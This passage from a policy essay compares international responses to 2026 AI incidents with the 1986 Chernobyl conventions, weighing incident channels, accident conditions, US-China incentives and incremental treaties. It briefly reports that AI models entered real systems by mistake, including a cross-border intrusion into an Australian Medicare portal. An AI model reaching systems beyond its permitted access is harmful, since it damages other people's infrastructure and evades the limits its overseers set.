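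China was more willing to regulate at home. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that month that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Abroad, China still wanted the UN to be the main forum.

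The pace was much slower than in 1986. Guterres's request that governments begin discussions came 116 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. By day 111 after Chernobyl, the experts in Vienna had finished both conventions. The only new commitment between the two leading powers was the incident channel, which requires little of either. One would expect roughly that from the nuclear case, though the channel came out of a state visit and the two governments might have agreed on it anyway.

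### Would a useful accident happen?

An accident probably has to be visible, traceable to its source and bad enough to frighten governments, but not so bad that they can't respond, if it is to lead to an agreement. The incidents of 2026 met most of these conditions. Nobody died, and the incidents could be traced because the companies said their models were responsible. But the harm was slight. Although at least one intrusion, involving the Australian Medicare portal, crossed a border, none did harm comparable to the contamination of milk after Chernobyl.

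A more harmful accident may be harder to trace, because a company that expects lawsuits has less reason to volunteer the facts than one reporting a test that went wrong.

Since AI models have already entered real systems by mistake, a more damaging accident of this kind seems likely enough to prepare for, but not to rely on. Governments would also learn little from it about much more capable systems. They can improve their chances of learning from it by requiring developers to keep access logs and report intrusions. A later accident would then be easier to trace, and governments would have less to argue about before negotiating.

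### Would the leading States gain?

In 1986 the nuclear powers had good reasons to sign the conventions. They needed public support for their reactors, and each could be downwind of another country's accident. The United States and China are in a partly similar position, because each has hospitals, banks and power grids that the other's AI systems could damage. The AI companies' appeal to the UN also resembles the nuclear governments' effort to restore confidence.

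Both States probably gain from exchanging warnings, then, and in September they agreed to do so. The evidence suggests that they would not agree to limit development. Washington opposes robust regulation, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two countries moving apart before the autumn. A severe accident could change this, but if either government concluded that it could build the technology more safely than the other, it might respond by speeding up.

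### Would a weak first treaty lead to a stronger one?

People who favour starting small can point out that a modest treaty creates contacts, habits and an institution. Joint exercises and a convention on reactor safety followed the two treaties of 1986. Later amendments made the 1987 ozone treaty much stronger. CeSIA's complaint about the Paris Call suggests the opposite worry, that governments and companies will sign something easy and feel they have done enough. The 1986 conventions give this worry some support too, since their main gaps remain.

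The convention on reactor safety came almost eight years after the first two. People who expect dangerous AI in 2050 can take comfort from that, but people who expect it within a few years can't take much. How far a first AI treaty would help later negotiators also depends on its contents. If it required States to keep incident logs, answer each other's questions and count their AI chips, it would give those negotiators information they could get in no other way, whereas a treaty that only repeated shared principles would give them nothing new.
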